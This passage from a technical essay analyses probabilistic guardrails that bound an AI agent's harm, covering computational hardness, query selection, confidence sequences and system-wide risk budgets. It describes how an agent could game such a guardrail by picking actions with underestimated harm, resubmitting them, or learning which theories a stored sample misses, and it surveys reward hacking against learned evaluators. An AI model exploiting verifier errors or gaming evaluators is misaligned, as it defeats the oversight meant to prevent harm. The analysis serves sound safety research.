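Several of the experiments used a list of forbidden phrases as the test for harm. A developer could program the system never to complete a phrase on the list, and it would then be trivial to prove that harm, as defined by this test, is impossible. But the model could still describe a forbidden ingredient in other words, so the proof would only rule out the listed phrases.

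### Computational hardness

A common objection to certified bounds is that the underlying problems are NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving them would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Even deciding whether one ordinary neural network is safe for every input in a range is NP-complete.

Average harm is just as hard to compute, even if every theory is trivial to evaluate. Take a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables, and treat each of the 2ⁿ ways of setting them as a theory, all equally likely a priori. Suppose that harm is certain and the data have a likelihood of 1 under every setting that satisfies the formula, while harm is impossible and the data have a likelihood of 4⁻ⁿ under the rest. If any setting satisfies the formula, harmful theories have almost all the posterior probability, and average harm is close to 1. If none does, average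 harm is 0. A method that could always tell these two cases apart would solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete.

This argument also applies to sampling, because a network that sampled accurately from every such posterior would almost always find a satisfying setting in a single draw, if one existed. When a certified method runs out of time, it returns a bound near 1, and the verifier blocks the action. But a sampler that misses every satisfying setting returns an estimate of zero, and the verifier allows an action that is almost certain to do harm.

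NP-hardness does not prove that no fast method exists. That depends on whether P equals NP, which remains an open question.

### Models built to be verified

Hardness results concern the worst case, and developers can choose models that are easier to verify. In one robot control task, training the controller for the bound raised the certified success rate from 0.67 to 0.97, while simulated success stayed at 1.00. Training a model to be easier to verify may also make it less accurate. With ordinary training, the traffic-sign classifier was 98% accurate, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify its behaviour on any image they tested. Robust training allowed certificates for about half the images but reduced accuracy to 72%.

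Even a loose bound can reduce the number of samples needed. If 97% of the posterior is provably harmless, sampling only has to show that average harm across the theories in the other 3% is at most 33 in a million. At δ = 0.01, that takes about 138,000 harmless draws from the 3%, compared with 4.6 million from the whole posterior. The result is still a confidence bound, and the sampler has to be accurate within the 3%, where it may be least reliable.

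Delgrange proposes building verification into the world model. The agent would learn a simplified model of its environment while a verifier checked the agent's plans and how closely the model matches reality. In one version, a language model writes the world model as a program in a formal language and revises it when the verifier finds a fault. If a warehouse robot finds a promising shortcut it has rarely taken, the model may predict that the route is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. The verifier would mark the route as uncertified, just as a bound on average harm counts unexamined theories as harmful. This is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of the mismatch between model and reality are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment.

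The most basic objection is that every certificate depends on the world model. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that accurate predictions alone do not show that a model is safe. They note that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalizes. Sampling from the same world model has this weakness too, but the objection still limits what a certificate can establish about the world. Measuring the mismatch between a learned model and reality again requires many samples, this time from the real environment, where sampling is more dangerous. To show with 99% confidence that the model and reality disagree on at most one step in a million, a developer would need 4.6 million representative steps in the real environment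 without a disagreement.

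## Many queries, and agents that search for underestimated harm

The bounds so far mostly apply to a single action. A deployed guardrail judges many actions, and the agent proposing them may be able to choose which to submit.

### Picking the lowest estimate

Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions, each with a harm probability of 1%, and the verifier takes 100 draws for each. The draws for an action show no harm with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so about 366 of the actions get an estimate of zero. An agent that proposes the action with the lowest estimate will propose one of these. Each of the 1,000 estimates is unbiased, but choosing the lowest makes the estimate for the proposed action too low.

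Confidence bounds have the same problem. At δ = 0.01, 100 harmless draws give a Clopper–Pearson bound of 4.5%. If the true harm probability of every action is 5%, about six of the 1,000 will produce 100 harmless draws. The bound is false for those six, and the agent picks one of them.

In the running example, an action just over the limit of one in a million passes the 4.6-million-draw test 1% of the time. An agent that submits it 459 times has a 99% chance of passing at least once. But an action at 4.5 times the limit passes only about once in a billion attempts, and more dangerous actions pass even less often.

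Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general result of this kind for automated judges of text. A program generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If large scoring errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most s · √(2 ln K) on average, apart from any error common to all the answers. This bound is 3.7 standard deviations for 1,000 answers and 6.4 for a billion.

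### Dividing δ among the queries

The remedy for sampling noise is to divide the allowed failure probability δ among the K bounds. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/K, then by the union bound the chance that any of them fails is at most δ, whether or not the failures are independent. The number of harmless draws needed per query rises from ln(1/δ)/θ to ln(K/δ)/θ, which grows only logarithmically with K. The table uses a total δ of 0.01.

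| Queries | Failure chance for each | Harmless draws for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 4.6 million |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 11.5 million |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 million |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹¹ | 25.3 million |

If each draw takes one second and a thousand processors run in parallel, each of a billion queries takes seven hours, compared with a little over an hour when there is only one query. Resubmissions count as queries. If the number of queries isn't known in advance, the verifier can give query number k a failure chance of 6δ/(π²k²). These chances add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The billionth query then needs about 47 million draws.

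The calculation assumes that the verifier makes fresh draws for each query, after the agent has committed to the action. Reusing one stored set of theories would take less computation, but an agent could exploit it. Suppose there are a billion equally likely theories, and the agent learns which ones are in a stored set of 25 million draws. The set misses about 97.5% of the theories. An action that causes harm under exactly the missed theories has an average harm of about 97.5%, but the estimate from the stored set is zero.

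Even an agent that sees only the verdicts learns something about the stored set of draws. K verdicts can form 2ᴷ patterns, and the union bound has to cover the action the agent would propose after each one. The set must therefore grow in proportion to K. For 1,000 queries, it must hold about 700 million draws, and the verifier must check every action against all of them.

### Stopping early with confidence sequences

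A verifier that needs millions of draws per action can save computation by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But if it recomputes an ordinary confidence bound after every draw and stops once the bound falls below the limit, an action whose harm probability is slightly above the limit will almost certainly pass eventually, because the count of harmful draws fluctuates. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, describe the same mistake in online experiments, where companies watch the results as they arrive.

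A confidence sequence avoids this by giving a bound after each draw, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that all the bounds hold. The verifier can therefore stop after any draw. The simplest construction, in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), assigns a failure probability of 6δ/(π²n²) to each sample size n and applies Hoeffding's inequality at every n. If the verifier used the zero-hit formula instead of Hoeffding's inequality, it would need about 40 million harmless draws.

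Tighter formulas need care. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide whether a model's rate of false statements on a prompt is acceptable. As printed, the formula allows a failure chance of δ/k at the k-th of the sample sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These chances add up to more than δ, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

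A better construction is based on betting. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) developed it for simulation-based statistical tests in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that each draw will be harmless. The odds are set so that the gambler's wealth can't grow on average if μ is at or above the limit. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If δ is 0.01, the verifier can therefore allow the action once the wealth reaches 100.

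In the zero-hit test, the gambler stakes all their wealth on each draw. One harmful draw ruins them, and without one their wealth reaches 100 after 4.6 million draws. A gambler who stakes half their wealth needs 9.2 million draws if none are harmful, but each harmful draw only halves their wealth, which adds 1.4 million draws to the test. With this stake, an action whose harm probability is half the limit passes after about 30 million draws on average, and one at a tenth of the limit passes after about 11 million.

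Making this bet against every possible limit at once gives a confidence sequence. For K queries, the gambler's target rises to K/δ. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) develops such tests for many hypotheses together. Being free to stop at any time requires a wider interval, but Howard and colleagues report a confidence sequence that is less than twice as wide as the usual fixed-sample interval across a 100,000-fold range of sample sizes.

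### An error that fresh draws repeat

These repairs work against sampling noise because it is new in every set of draws. They don't correct amortization error, which is fixed for each action and so stays the same with fresh draws or a smaller δ.

If the waterworks sampler never draws theory C, the switch to the new disinfectant passes every time it is submitted, even though its probability of harm is 2,000 times the limit. An agent that finds such an action can use it repeatedly, whereas an action that passed only by chance in the sampling will probably be blocked the next time.

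The agent can pick a plan that the guardrail misjudges without looking for errors. Suppose it wants the cheapest of a million plans, and the 1,000 cheapest are all dangerous because they cut corners. The guardrail blocks 990 of these and lets 10 through. It classifies 99.999% of the plans correctly, but the cheapest plan that passes is certain to be dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about reward models, networks trained to predict how much people will like an output. When a system optimizes such an estimate, the error on the option it picks is what matters, and the average error is a poor guide to it.

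The Scientist AI paper assumes that its Predictor is accurate on typical deployment queries. Formally, these include queries that an agent selects, because Bengio and colleagues define the distribution by whatever process selects queries at run time. But they hold that distribution fixed while training improves the Predictor, and an agent that exploits the Predictor's mistakes will change its queries when the mistakes change. The paper excludes adversarial queries. Bengio and colleagues' paper on a Bayesian oracle lists as an open problem how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

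A bound that covers all actions at once is safe from this kind of search. If someone proves that TV(P, q) is at most 0.5 in a million, the sampler cannot understate any action's probability of harm by more than that. With an exact posterior, the bound on true harm from the set of plausible theories is equally safe, because its single δ covers every action.

### Evidence from learned evaluators

Optimizing against learned evaluators has repeatedly led to outputs that they score wrongly. *CriticHack* (2026) studied reward models that score a robot's behaviour from images, and found failures that were masked on the subset of cases that optimization amplified. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examined evaluators that grade each step of a chain of reasoning. Models trained against them reached near-perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated, and part of the gain in score came from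 changes in style.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a recurring pattern across training methods and model sizes in which the score keeps rising while real quality levels off and then falls. Another review, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), finds exploitation whether the optimization changes a model's weights, selects among its outputs or rewrites its prompts. It also warns that the studies use different tasks and measures, so they don't support a single numerical law.

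These evaluators mostly score quality, not harm, and they don't average over sampled theories, so the evidence is indirect. But a neural sampler is also a trained network with fixed errors, and an agent can test a guardrail repeatedly by proposing actions to it.

### Abstention, limited search, more models and retraining

A guardrail can abstain when it is uncertain, as Bengio and colleagues recommend. They assume that withholding an answer is conservative, but it may not be for a system that has to keep a city's water running. Abstention also requires some sign of uncertainty, and the guardrail gets no such sign from a theory it has missed.

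Limiting the agent's search can guarantee a bound on risk. Let β be the share of actions from some reference source, such as a record of what human operators do, that are dangerous but pass the guardrail. If the agent draws n actions from that source and picks its favourite, the chance that it picks a dangerous action that passes is at most nβ. With β at one in a billion and n at 1,000, this is one in a million. However, showing with 99% confidence that β is that small takes 4.6 billion reference actions whose true harm is known, and the guardrail must not pass any dangerous ones among them.

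Developers often limit how far a trained model's behaviour may diverge from a reference, but this can be a weak restriction. An average divergence of one nat allows an agent to choose dangerous actions 6% of the time, even if the reference chooses them once in a billion times. According to *PIRA* (2025), such limits reduce exploitation but often leave some of the model's potential unused.

Another reply is to use several independently trained models. Afrin and Shihab show how the benefit depends on the correlation between the models' errors. If J judges have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, their mean score is as accurate as that of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In one audit, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

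Checking whether the judges disagree doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, it gets the same scores as a better answer judged correctly. Two samplers trained on the same data could likewise both miss the lead in the pipes and agree that the switch is safe.

On 120 school mathematics problems with up to 32 candidate answers each, a panel of five judges picked slightly better answers than single judges and overstated the answers' quality less. Afrin and Shihab also tested a certificate that bounds the error after a search. When calibrated on 80 pairs of answers, the certificate was valid but too loose to be informative. They estimate that useful precision would take about 100,000 pairs.

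Developers can also retrain an evaluator on the errors they find. The method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates the reward model continually, using the internal states of the model being trained, so that there is no fixed pattern to exploit. The survey of reward hacking reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows exploitation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

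Retraining needs a rule for when to stop looking for errors, and *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides one. A developer tests the system on tasks like those it will meet after release and records each new kind of failure. A confidence sequence bounds the probability that the next task will produce a new kind of failure, and the developer stops testing once this bound is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, the method gave tighter bounds than the Good–Turing estimator, a standard tool from 1953 for estimating how much remains unseen.

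The method assumes that a kind of failure, once seen, never counts as new again. Retraining a neural network can break this assumption by undoing earlier fixes. The basic guarantee also assumes that the tested tasks come from the same distribution as later ones. Li and colleagues extend it to cases where the two distributions differ in a known way, but an agent that searches for the remaining failures changes the distribution in ways that aren't known beforehand.

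### A limit for each action and a limit for the system

Even a guardrail that makes no errors can allow a lot of harm. If a billion actions each have a harm probability of one in a million, the expected number of harms is 1,000. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day at this level of risk, which produces one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, although their formula rounds it to 1.)

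The slot-machine experiment shows the same effect. With a harm threshold of 0.1, the machine often exploded even under the guardrail that used the true probability of harm. If every pull has a harm probability of 0.1, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such totals from small tests. They measure how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are point estimates and assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones.

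Limiting the whole system's probability of harm takes far more draws than guarding against selection. Dividing δ among a billion queries multiplied the draws per query by 5.5. Splitting a system-wide harm limit of one in a million across a billion actions leaves only 10⁻¹⁵ for each, and a bound that low takes 2.5 × 10¹⁶ draws per action, all harmless.

Dividing the limit equally is safe but can be much too strict, because the total risk depends on how the harms are correlated. Suppose that under every theory, each action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. Over a billion actions, the expected number of harms is 1,000, and some harm is practically certain. Suppose instead that under one theory, with a posterior probability of one in a million, every action causes harm, and under all other theories no action does. Each action has the same average probability of harm,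 so the expected number of harms is still 1,000, but the probability that any harm occurs is only one in a million.

When harm requires several steps to succeed, a cause shared by those steps raises the risk, as when theory C governed all three steps of a harmful sequence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a limit on each step's success probability that holds after every possible history, not only on average.

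The total also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. In one of their calculations, a dangerous task has four milestones, and an AI agent fails ten test attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, we can be 97.5% confident from these results that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts.

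Bengio and colleagues give Scientist AI one threshold for each released answer and another for the whole deployment. They acknowledge that many individually acceptable releases could have a larger combined effect, and they assume, without proving it, that this effect stays within the deployment threshold. If the increases in log-odds added up, 100 releases that each contributed 0.1 would raise the probability of harm from one in a million to about 2%. They suggest a risk budget that the system uses up as it releases answers, but leave the details to future work.

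Sampled bounds would use up such a budget quickly. Even for an action that can't cause harm, the bound is still one in a million after 25 million harmless draws, so a total budget of 1% allows only 10,000 such actions.

The verifier could instead check the agent as a whole, with each draw consisting of a theory and a simulation of the entire deployment under it. By the zero-hit formula, 4.6 million simulations without harm show with 99% confidence that the average probability of any harm is at most one in a million. For a deployment of a billion actions, this requires simulating 4.6 × 10¹⁵ actions, compared with 2.5 × 10²⁵ draws for separate bounds. But the bound holds only if the agent doesn't change after the check, and the simulations can't reveal harm that occurs only under theories the sampler misses.
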